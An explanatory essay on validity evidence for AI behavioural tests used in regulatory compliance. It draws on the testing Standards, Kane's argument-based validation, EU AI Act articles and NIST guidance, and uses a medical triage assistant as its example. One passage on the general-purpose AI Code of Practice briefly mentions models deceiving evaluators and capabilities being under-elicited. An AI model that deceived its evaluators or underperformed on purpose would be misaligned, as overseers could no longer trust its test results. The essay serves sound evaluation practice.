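# Validity evidence for AI behavioural tests used in compliance

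## Behavioural tests, conformity assessment and validity evidence

A behavioural test of an AI system is a fixed procedure that gives the system inputs, records what it does and turns the record into a score. Developers run such tests to compare models and find faults. Regulators and the companies that place AI systems on the market also want to use the scores to show that a system meets a legal requirement. Before anyone relies on a score in that way, somebody has to show that the test is suitable for that purpose. Psychologists and educational testers have argued about how to do this since the early 1950s. Their current professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Three American organisations publish it together: the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational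 Research Association (AERA). The central idea of the Standards is validity evidence, which is evidence that justifies a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use.

### The parts of a behavioural test

Suppose a company has built a triage assistant on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in text. People type in their symptoms, and the assistant tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day, or wait. The company tests it on 500 descriptions of urgent cases, counts any advice to wait as a failure, and claims a failure rate below 2%. This test has the same parts as most LLM evaluations.

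The items are the 500 case descriptions, such as a message from a 58-year-old whose chest has felt tight for an hour. The instructions are the text that the model receives with each item, such as a sentence telling it to choose one of the three kinds of advice. The settings are everything else that affects the run, including the version of the model, how much randomness the software allows in its choice of words (the "temperature"), whether the model may search the web or ask the patient a question, and how many attempts it gets per case. A scoring rule then turns each answer into a pass or a failure. Some answers are hard to classify. If the assistant writes "rest for now, but go to hospital if it gets worse", one doctor might count that as advice to wait and another might not. The aggregate score is the number of failures divided by 500. It must be below the company's line of 2%, so the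 model can fail at most nine cases (1.8%).

Changing any of these parts makes a different test, even if the name stays the same. Adding "if in doubt, send the patient to hospital" to the instructions could cut the failures without making the model any better at telling an emergency from a minor complaint.

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider (the organisation that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market) or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have done this for decades, and the EU AI Act extends the practice to high-risk AI systems. The manufacturer identifies the applicable requirements, tests the product against them, records the results in a technical file and signs a declaration. For some products, an independent body must check the work first. An engineer can test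 a lift's brake directly by overloading the car and seeing whether the brake holds. Testing a triage assistant on 500 typed cases shows much less directly whether it will be safe for the people who use it, so validity evidence is needed to support that conclusion.

### Did the system pass, and does passing show anything?

People who discuss test results often confuse whether the assistant passed with whether passing shows anything about safe triage. Applying the scoring rule and counting is enough to answer the first question, but the second is about the test itself, so recounting cannot answer it.

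A program with no medical knowledge that replies "call an ambulance" to every message would pass all 500 cases. The score would be calculated correctly, but the program would be useless for triage. The test cannot reveal this because it contains no patient who could safely have waited. A failing score can also mislead. If the scoring software accepts only answers that contain the word "emergency", it will wrongly fail an assistant that writes "go to A&E now", and the provider may retrain a system that was working properly.

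A new version of the assistant needs a new run of the test, but the test itself does not automatically need a new study. It may need one if, for instance, the new version's training data included the 500 cases and the old version's did not.

### How the meaning of validity changed

Under the early definition, a test is valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. Most people still use the word in roughly that sense, but the definition gives little help with checking the claim. Researchers can check a test that selects trainee pilots by seeing who completes the training, but nobody has a perfect independent measure of anxiety, or of safe triage advice, to compare a test with.

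In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct, the characteristic a test is meant to measure, gets its meaning from a network of lawlike statements that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The tester derives predictions from the network and checks them. If the triage score reflects safe advice, it should get worse when the company swaps in a model with less medical knowledge and stay the same when only the patient's name changes. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the way the experiment was run, so this kind of validation is slow and never quite finished.

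The professional guidance absorbed the idea in stages, and *Validating assessments* (Sireci and Padilla, 2014) traces the changes edition by edition. A 1952 draft had four categories of validity: predictive, status, content and congruent. The 1954 recommendations replaced two of the names and introduced "construct" validity. From 1966 to 1985 there were three kinds (criterion-related, construct-related and content-related), called first types, then aspects, then categories. The 1999 edition replaced kinds of validity with five sources of evidence. The change mattered because, with separate types, a test maker could collect whichever kind of evidence was easiest to get and declare the test valid.

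The psychologist Samuel Messick made much of the argument for the change, first in a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement* (1989) and then in the article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Messick held that validity is a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Test content, prediction and the rest are kinds of evidence used in that judgement. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence, a position specialists still dispute.

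In 2014, AERA, APA and NCME likewise defined validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. They reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect because validation applies to an interpretation for a use. In one of their examples, evidence that mathematics test scores place pupils well in their next course does not justify using the same scores to judge teachers.

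Similarly, the designers of a published medical benchmark may have good evidence that it ranks models sensibly for research purposes. A provider who cites the benchmark score as proof that a triage assistant is safe to sell is proposing a new interpretation of the score, and under the Standards must justify it, with new evidence if necessary. One can put this principle into practice with the measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument-based approach, which involves writing out every claim that connects the recorded behaviour to the decision.

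### The five sources of evidence

AERA, APA and NCME group validity evidence under five sources.

- Evidence based on test content concerns how well the items, their wording and their format represent the area that the score should cover. Emergency doctors might compare the 500 triage cases with a list of urgent conditions and find forty heart attacks but no infant with sepsis.
- Evidence based on response processes concerns how the test taker arrives at an answer, and how the scorers arrive at their marks. Researchers might strip the symptoms out of each case, leave phrases such as "sudden onset" in place, and see whether the assistant still sends everyone to hospital.
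- Evidence based on internal structure concerns whether the relations among the items fit the construct. If the assistant handles every cardiac case and fails most of the paediatric ones, a single failure rate lumps together two quite different performances.
- Evidence based on relations to other variables concerns how scores line up with measures from outside the test, including a criterion, which is a separately measured outcome that the score should predict. Versions of the assistant with fewer failures on the test should also tell fewer urgent patients to wait in a pilot where nurses check the advice.
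- Evidence based on consequences concerns what happens once people act on the scores, including effects that nobody intended. If a pass depends only on urgent cases, developers may tune the assistant until it sends nearly everyone to hospital, and emergency departments fill with people who have colds.

A validation need not include all five sources of evidence, but it must support every proposition on which the interpretation rests. Strong support for one proposition does not make up for missing support for another. If the company claims only that this version fails on fewer than 2% of these 500 cases, accurate scoring and repeatable results provide most of the evidence it needs. A claim that patients will be safe also requires evidence about how the cases were chosen and how the system behaves in real use. Sireci and Padilla point out that no single study is enough to support a claim of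 that kind. They also rank response processes among the hardest sources of evidence to gather and analyse. This evidence may be slightly easier to gather for LLMs, because an experimenter can give the same model thousands of edited versions of one item, far more than a human test taker could complete.

### Missing content, irrelevant influences and reliability

Most problems with interpreting test scores are of two kinds, which the testing literature commonly calls construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of what its designers want to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that factors unrelated to what they want to measure affect the score.

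The triage test would suffer from construct underrepresentation if all 500 cases were tidy messages in fluent English that open with the main symptom. Real patients may mention chest pain only after backache and poor sleep, or write in a second language. Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. If the software cuts every answer off at 100 words, a long-winded assistant may never reach its advice, and the scorers will mark a failure that is weak evidence about its medical judgement. If the cases come from a textbook that was in the training data, the assistant may do well by recall. Nearly every test has some of both problems, and they matter in practice when they are large enough to change the decision.

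Reliability, as distinct from validity, is the extent to which scores or verdicts stay the same when someone repeats the test procedure. Testers need it because a score that varies widely between runs supports no firm conclusion. But repetition exposes only the errors that vary between runs.

A little algebra makes this plain. Suppose that a consumer organisation runs the triage test on many different assistants, and that each observed score is the sum of three independent parts: *C*, the contribution of safe triage advice; *I*, a steady irrelevant influence, such as familiarity with textbook phrasing; and *E*, random error. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that comes back on repetition:

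reliability = (Var(*C*) + Var(*I*)) / (Var(*C*) + Var(*I*) + Var(*E*))

The numerator of the reliability coefficient includes the irrelevant variance as well as the construct variance, because the irrelevant part is the same each time the test is repeated. If the construct variance is 50, the irrelevant variance 40 and the random error variance 10, reliability is 0.90. Most test makers would be pleased with that figure, but only half of the variance between assistants relates to safe triage.

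The problem takes a simpler form in a compliance case, where there is usually just one system to judge. If the assistant tells 1% of textbook patients to wait but 6% of real ones, ten repetitions of the test with textbook patients will each give a figure near 1%. The provider then has a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the agreement between runs makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

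### Borsboom's causal view

Some theorists think validity theory has gone wrong since Cronbach and Meehl. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden returned to the early question of whether a test measures what it should. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature is real and changes in it make the column rise and fall.

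On this account, validity is a fact about the test, regardless of what evidence anyone has collected, and validation is the separate activity of gathering that evidence. A correlation with a later outcome is not enough for validity, and the consequences of testing are not part of the concept. The account also exposes a weakness in the Standards' definition, because an interpretation can have excellent support at one time and still be false. Borsboom and colleagues can say that the test behind such an interpretation was never valid, whereas someone who defines validity as degree of support has to say that it was valid until the evidence changed.

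An LLM may not meet the existence condition. The triage assistant may have no general disposition towards safe advice, only many separate habits, such as one for chest pain in older men and another for slurred speech. In that case, on the causal view, the total score measures no attribute. The company's claim could still hold, because a failure rate over a well-drawn sample of cases estimates how often failures happen, whether or not they share a single inner cause. Claims that name a trait, such as "this model is cautious", are harder to support because they imply predictions about situations that the test did not include. Without some common cause, there is little reason to expect those predictions to hold.

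The Standards' definition is more useful for compliance work because a regulator has to decide about a particular use. A causal link between the attribute and the score does not show whether 2% is low enough or whether the cases resemble the patients. It is still worth checking for that link when a score is named after a trait.

### The status of the Standards

The 2014 edition is the current one. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the governing bodies of all three associations have approved it as best practice for their members. It is not a law, and it does not bind anyone who tests AI systems. It has been free to read since March 2021, and the official copies in English and Spanish are on AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files* page.

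A revision of the Standards is well advanced. A call for comments on the existing text was announced in June 2023 and ran until mid-August through an APA web portal (Ellis, *Comments Being Accepted for the 2014 Edition of the Standards*, 2023). A year later the three bodies chose a joint committee of 16 from nearly 200 nominations to lead the rewriting (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The programme for NCME's annual meeting in April 2026 had three sessions on the revision, one each for the foundations, operations and applications chapters (NCME, *Moving Measurement Forward*, 2026). In June NCME's president wrote that the work was on track for public comment in early fall (NCME, *President's Message*, 2026). That stage may have been delayed, because in October APA's portal was inviting comments on an unrelated resolution but not on a draft of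 the Standards (APA, 2026). This is weak evidence, since the three bodies could collect comments elsewhere this time.

The new edition may or may not cover tests of AI systems. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, found that respondents wanted it to address AI, machine learning and automation. In educational testing, that usually means AI that writes or scores tests for people. The 2014 text is written throughout for human test takers, so applying it to an LLM means reasoning by analogy. Its rules about interpretations and uses are easy to apply because they govern what people do with scores. Methods that compare large numbers of test takers are harder to apply when a provider wants a verdict on a single model.

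## What the law and technical standards ask of a test today

If the company behind the triage assistant sells it in the European Union, the company's duties will come mainly from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act's testing rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists those uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and emergency triage. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside check under the laws in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device rules. Providers of both kinds must test their systems before selling them, but it is much less clear whether they must also show that the test is any good.

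### Testing duties for high-risk systems

Under *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The triage company would have to choose its metric (the rate of advice to wait) and its threshold (2%) before running the 500 cases. That stops it from seeing the result first and then setting the threshold just above it. It could still choose an easy test that a program sending everyone to hospital would pass. Article 9 gives no method for setting the threshold. It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgement.

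*Article 10*, on data, comes closest to requiring validity evidence. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. A set of triage cases without any infants would be hard to defend under this rule. Article 10(2)(d) adds that providers must formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The triage company might write that its typed cases represent the urgent complaints of real users. Someone validating the test under the Standards would start with much the same statement and then check it, but Article 10 sets out no procedure for doing so. The article also covers only the data, not the scoring rule, the instructions to the model or the settings.

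*Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, where a hospital that buys the assistant would find the failure rate. The Commission need only "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers need not use the results. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine learning research to examine how hard these provisions will be to implement, partly to help the people who will develop those benchmarks.

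The provider records all this in the technical documentation. Under *Annex IV*, the documentation must describe the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics, and include test logs and signed, dated reports. It must also give the accuracy for particular groups of people. Point 4 requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system", which is the closest the Act comes to a general requirement for validity evidence. Annex IV sets no minimum for this description. A strict assessor could interpret it as requiring a lot of evidence, but the triage company could also answer with one paragraph explaining that it counts missed emergencies because they are the most dangerous mistake.

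A provider can complete its testing without evidence from real use. Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended that permission to more kinds of product. A pilot in which nurses check the assistant's advice would therefore be lawful, subject to safeguards.

### Who examines the test

For most uses in Annex III, no outsider has to read the file, so a weak rule about tests matters more than it would if a competent outsider did. The table combines the conformity assessment routes in *Article 43* with the amended text and dates in the European Union's 2026 regulation.

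| Type of system | Who carries out the conformity assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider alone, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, where such standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
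| The other uses in Annex III, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated for this work. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

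A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI, which requires it to verify its own quality management system, examine its own documentation and confirm that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. Authorities can investigate later, but the system may already be in use. If the people who wrote the 500 test cases also judge whether the cases are suitable, the procedure has no step that would correct their mistakes.

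Under *Annex VII*, a notified body can obtain full access to the test data where it needs it, and can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's testing, it must carry out "adequate tests" itself. It can access the trained model only as a last resort. These rules allow an assessor to ask for validity evidence, but since Annex VII does not define "adequate", one notified body might accept 500 textbook cases where another would insist on a pilot.

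The triage assistant could follow either route. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments and chatbots that trigger emergency medical services as examples of high-risk uses under Annex III, provided they make no clinical assessment. Providers would assess these systems themselves. But under draft Commission guidelines described in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), triage systems may also count as medical devices. The lawyer Nils Lölfing told Eglovitch that an AI device is high-risk if it needs a notified body, which in practice means roughly Class IIa and above. Under the amended Article 43, a system that fits both categories follows the procedure in the product law.

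An assistant that reads symptoms and tells people to wait seems to be making a clinical assessment, so it probably belongs on the medical device route. But the draft guidelines give weight to the product's intended purpose, which the provider writes. A company that wants to avoid outside examination therefore has some reason to describe its product as a tool for sorting a queue.

### The timetable and the unfinished standards

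None of these testing duties binds a provider of a high-risk system yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 regulation, they were postponed because standards and guidance were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An LLM product may not keep this exemption for long, since companies often replace the underlying model. The duties for medical devices could be reduced before they take effect. The Commission must adopt acts by August 2027 that specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and those acts may limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.

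One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is now in place. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in a wider suite still in development. The Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal in October, and the standard became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It concerns quality management, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17 of the Act. Following it should help a company to assign responsibilities, keep records and control changes, but a company can do all of that and still run a poor test.

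As long as standards covering accuracy, data and the other requirements are missing, biometric providers would need a notified body to assess their systems. For the other uses in Annex III, the provider describes its own solutions in the technical file and then approves them itself.

### General-purpose models

The LLM underneath the triage assistant may be a general-purpose AI model, meaning one built for many tasks. Such models do not go through conformity assessment. Instead, Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These duties have applied since August 2025.

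When the Act was adopted, its term "standardised" had little to refer to. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) noted that no standards existed to promote the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations, and proposed four aims: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three also appear in the appendix on model evaluations in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily to help show that they meet their duties. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, kept the same three in a safety framework based partly on the Code.

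The terms "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility" come from experimental design. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the setting the evaluators used and does not come from a fault in the method, such as test questions leaking into the training data. It has external validity if the result also holds in other settings. It is reproducible if another team with the same materials gets a consistent result.

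These requirements go well beyond Articles 9 to 15, but they leave out part of what the Standards cover. Suppose a developer uses a multiple-choice virology quiz to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The quiz might contain no errors, and a second team might get the same score, while the result mostly reflects recall of facts. The external validity requirement covers part of this problem, since a quiz score may predict little about practical help. But it does not require the developer to say what the quiz is meant to measure, and without that it is hard to judge what the questions leave out.

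Naming these qualities also does not establish how to demonstrate them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for each stage from design to documentation. It covers benchmarks and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Providers do not have to follow these suggestions.

The Code is more specific about elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra computing time and further training that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected conditions of use. These requirements guard against what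 the Standards call construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a clumsy prompt can lower a model's score on a dangerous task. Because a low score on such a task is reassuring, the developer has little commercial reason to look for the fault.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should receive adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations and chains of thought. So on paper, a signatory's tests of a general-purpose model face more outside scrutiny than a self-assessed hiring system or triage queue. But the Code has limited legal force. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation state that codes of practice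 give no presumption of conformity.

### What laboratories and US guidance add

Testing laboratories have had a rule for decades on when a method must be validated. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that uses a standard method must verify that it can perform the procedure properly. It must validate a non-standard method, a method it developed itself, or a standard method that it has modified or wants to use outside the intended scope. The 2017 edition requires validation to be as extensive as the application needs.

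Ways to validate a method include comparing its results with those of another validated method, checking for bias against a reference material, varying the conditions to see whether the result changes, and comparing results between laboratories. The laboratory must keep a record of the procedure, the requirements, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. If it changes the method in a way that affects the original validation, it must validate the method again.

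By this rule, the 500-case triage test is a laboratory-developed method and needs validation before anyone reports a result from it. A published medical benchmark would also need validation if the company rewrote its instructions, or if it was built for research and the company used it to support a safety claim. Some validation techniques transfer easily to AI tests, such as varying the wording of the cases, but those that rely on a reference standard do not, because no laboratory can supply a reference assistant with a certified failure rate of 1.5%. The AI Act does not require a provider's own test team to work to ISO/IEC 17025.

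In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Under MEASURE 2.5, organisations should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" before deployment and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. NIST uses "valid" in the engineering sense, to describe a system that meets the requirements for its intended use, whereas the Standards apply the word to the interpretation of a score. An organisation could therefore try to satisfy MEASURE 2.5 by presenting good test results without examining the test. MEASURE 2.13 partly fills this gap by calling on organisations to evaluate whether their metrics and testing processes are effective. The accompanying playbook recommends approaches to construct, internal and external validity.

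NIST's AI 800-2, released as a public draft in January 2026, deals more directly with LLM tests. It offers practices for automated benchmark evaluations, from defining the objective and choosing a benchmark to running it and reporting the results. Starting with the objective is sound because evaluators otherwise tend to pick a convenient benchmark and work out afterwards what it might show. Like the framework, AI 800-2 creates no legal duty.

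### A legal rule that demands validity evidence

US employment law shows that a legal text can be much more exacting. Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 to interpret the ban on discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The guidelines cover interviews, written tests and any other procedure employers use to choose among candidates.

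If a hiring test has an adverse impact, the employer must validate it, justify it in another way that the law allows, or switch to a procedure that removes the impact. As a rule of thumb, the agencies look for a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 60% of men pass the test and 42% of women do, the ratio is 0.70, which is below that threshold. Smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant.

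The 1978 text accepts three kinds of validation study, and nearly all of them start from an analysis of the job.

- In a criterion-related study, the employer shows that scores are related to important measures of job performance, such as output or error rates. The people in the study should resemble the normal applicants. The relationship should ordinarily be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and the employer must guard against bias in the performance measures.
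- In a content study, the employer shows that the test is a representative sample of important work, or of the knowledge and skills that the work needs. A typing test for typists is the obvious case. The agencies do not allow this kind of study alone to support tests of broad traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership. They expect an estimate of reliability where one is feasible.
- In a construct study, the employer identifies a trait that matters for the job, shows that the test measures it, and shows that the trait is related to important work behaviour. The last step needs support from one or more criterion-related studies. The agencies warn that the whole undertaking is extensive and arduous.

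Under the text, employers also cannot use a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional material or the number of other employers who use it in place of evidence of validity. A similar rule for AI would prevent the triage company from relying on a benchmark merely because every large developer reports a score on it.

The Uniform Guidelines have obvious weaknesses as a model for AI. Their three kinds of study match an older view of validity that was dropped from the Standards in 1999. Their purpose is to prevent discrimination, so an employer may use a worthless test without validating it if all groups pass at similar rates. Enforcement also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact, although private claimants could still sue under Title VII.

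Even so, the employer in the example must produce a particular kind of study, on suitable people, with a result a court can examine. The AI Act requires no equivalent study. The triage company must set its 2% threshold in advance, use representative cases, keep signed logs and explain why its metric is appropriate. It does not have to show that assistants with fewer failures on the 500 cases also tell fewer seriously ill people to wait in real use.

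## Stating what a pass is meant to show

The triage company cannot work out what evidence it needs until it has written down what a pass on its 500 cases is meant to show. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) divides validation into two steps. The tester first writes an interpretation/use argument, the chain of claims that leads from recorded behaviour to a decision based on the score. The tester then checks whether the chain is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible.

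### Writing the claim down

The validity chapter of the Standards begins with Standard 1.0, which calls for a clear statement of each intended interpretation for a specified use, and appropriate evidence for each. Under Standard 1.1, the test developer must also describe the construct and say which population the test is for. In human testing, that population is the people who take the test. For an AI test, the provider has to describe two populations: the versions of the system that the result covers, and the users whose requests the test items represent.

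Here is the triage example in full. The assistant will run on hospital websites in Ireland, where adults type in English about their own symptoms or a child's. Nobody checks a reply before the patient reads it. Emergency doctors have written 500 opening messages, each from somebody who needs an ambulance or a doctor that day. The company gives version 4 of the assistant each message once, with its release instructions and settings, and allows no follow-up questions. The assistant advises waiting in nine cases, or 1.8%, and the company writes:

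> In the year after release, version 4 of the assistant, with its release instructions and settings, will advise waiting in fewer than 2% of urgent complaints. This covers complaints that adults in Ireland type in English into hospital websites, about themselves or a child. A rate below 2% is low enough for hospitals to use the assistant without a nurse checking each reply.

A pilot that found a rate of 5% would refute this claim. The claim also clearly does not cover patients who could safely wait or what people do after reading the advice.

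Standards 1.2 to 1.5 cover what must accompany such a claim. Standard 1.2 requires the company to give its reasons for the interpretation and summarise the evidence, including any that points the other way. Standard 1.3 covers interpretations that readers are likely to make but nobody has checked. For example, a hospital manager might take "1.8% failures" to mean that the assistant is right 98.2% of the time. The test contained no minor complaints, so the company should warn against that reading.

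Standard 1.4 makes whoever proposes a new use responsible for justifying it, so a hospital that wanted to offer the assistant in Polish would have to justify that use. Standard 1.5 applies when somebody promises a specific outcome. If the company claims in its brochure that the assistant will shorten queues in emergency departments, it must give its grounds for expecting that.

### The four links and what could break them

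Kane's chain usually has four links. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for educators, follows them from an observed performance to a recorded score, from single scores to performance across the test setting, from there to real life, and finally to a decision. The triage company's chain looks like this:

1. Scoring: the nine recorded failures are all the cases, and the only cases, in which the assistant advised an urgent patient to wait.
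2. Generalisation: the failure rate would also be below 2% on other cases written in the same way, and on repeated runs.
3. Extrapolation: the rate would be below 2% for real patients on hospital websites.
4. Decision: a rate below 2% justifies putting the assistant on the market for use without a nurse.

Each link has at least one rival explanation, another way the same result could have come about. For scoring, the obvious one is that the scorer was too lenient. Suppose six of the replies marked as passes said "rest for now, but go to hospital if it gets worse", and emergency doctors would have failed all six. The correct count would then be 15 failures, or 3%, and the assistant would not have passed.

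Machine learning researchers know the generalisation link best. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning benchmarks and describes this step as ordinary statistical estimation. The observed error, averaged over the test cases, estimates the expected error, averaged over everything the same source could produce. The paper gives three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

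Each condition points to another possible explanation for the triage result. The assistant may have seen the cases in training, or the company may have tried a dozen versions on the same 500 cases and kept the best. The doctors may have written 40 variations on one heart attack, which carry less information than 40 unrelated cases. Or the assistant may have been lucky, since even with a long-run failure rate of 2.5%, it would fail nine or fewer of 500 independent cases about one time in five.

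Extrapolation is harder, because the company's doctors, not real patients, wrote the messages. The rival explanation is that the assistant does well on clear, complete descriptions and badly on the vague ones that frightened people type. Experience with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, shows how much a small change of source can matter. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by imitating the original procedure, and the models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how often a model will be wrong. In compliance testing, the legal question is usually whether one system stays under a fixed limit, which can't be determined from a ranking.

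The decision link can fail even if the first three hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether the decision rule reflects the benefits and drawbacks that matter, whether it is fair across subgroups, and whether it has harmful effects on the wider system. Suppose 50 of the 500 cases concern children and seven of the nine failures are among them. The failure rate is then 14% for children and 0.4% for adults, and few hospitals would consider the overall rate of 1.8% a good reason to let parents use the assistant. The 2% limit also needs to be justified, because it might be generous if a nurse on a telephone line misses 0.5% of urgent cases and strict if the nurse misses 6%.

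A test can be useful even when the evidence for this last link is insufficient. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* reports on a checklist for surgeons who prepare and dock a surgical robot. The checklist's simple yes/no format supports the scoring link, agreement between independent raters supports generalisation, and the use of a working robot partly supports extrapolation. The paper concludes that the evidence is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. A provider of an AI system could reach a similar conclusion about its own test and use it to find faults without relying on it for market access.

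When a link is weak, the tester can collect more evidence or narrow the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka make narrowing the last of their four steps, after defining the inference, listing its conditions and gathering evidence for and against them. The triage company might restrict its claim to adults, or require a nurse to check each reply, and then go through the chain again. *The interpretation-use argument* mentions a complaint that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical. The complaint has some merit, because the method requires a tester to list the assumptions but gives no figure for how much evidence each one needs.

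### Sound studies that do not join up

Different people often supply the evidence for different links. A developer tests the underlying model, the triage company tests its product, and a hospital runs a pilot. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each study can be sound while the chain has no support, because the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the next. Reynolds proposes comparing the two on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the company tested version 4 alone and the hospital tested version 3 with a nurse reading the replies, the results are about different objects, and somebody has to show that the difference does not matter.

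Some legal research tools search trusted databases, and vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Reynolds cites tests by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The databases may have been reliable, but the vendors had inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of the source, with no observations to connect the two.

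A subtler failure can occur when the studies do match. Suppose that nurses check the triage advice, and that the company wants to know how much wrong advice still reaches patients. For an assistant with a given test score, the calculation is:

P(wrong advice reaches patient | score) = P(wrong advice | score) × P(nurse misses it | wrong advice, score)

The last term depends on the assistant's score as well as on the advice being wrong. Companies may know only how often nurses catch errors on average across several assistants, and that average can mislead. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 urgent patients. The better one gives 20 wrong replies, mostly subtle, and nurses catch 10. The worse one gives 100, mostly blatant, and nurses catch 98. The nurses catch 108 of 120 errors, or 90%. Applying that 90% to the better assistant predicts that two wrong replies will reach patients, when ten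 do. Reynolds gives a legal version of this problem, in which the highest-scoring systems make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Why "the model is safe" cannot be tested

Companies often prefer a shorter claim, such as "the model is safe", which doesn't specify the users, the kind of harm or the acceptable rate. If the pilot goes badly, the company can say it meant safe when supervised, or safer than a search engine, so no result could count against the claim. Kane considers an interpretation or use that is not well defined to be not valid, rather than merely unproven.

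Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a way of sorting claims by the evidence they need. They separate criteria, which people can observe directly, from constructs, which they cannot. They then ask whether the claim is about the thing the tester measured or about something else. Applied to the triage test, their framework gives roughly this:

| Claim based on the pass | What the claim is about | Evidence needed |
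|---|---|---|
| The assistant advises waiting in under 2% of urgent cases like these | The criterion that the company measured | The cases cover the relevant complaints, and the result holds in every setting the claim mentions |
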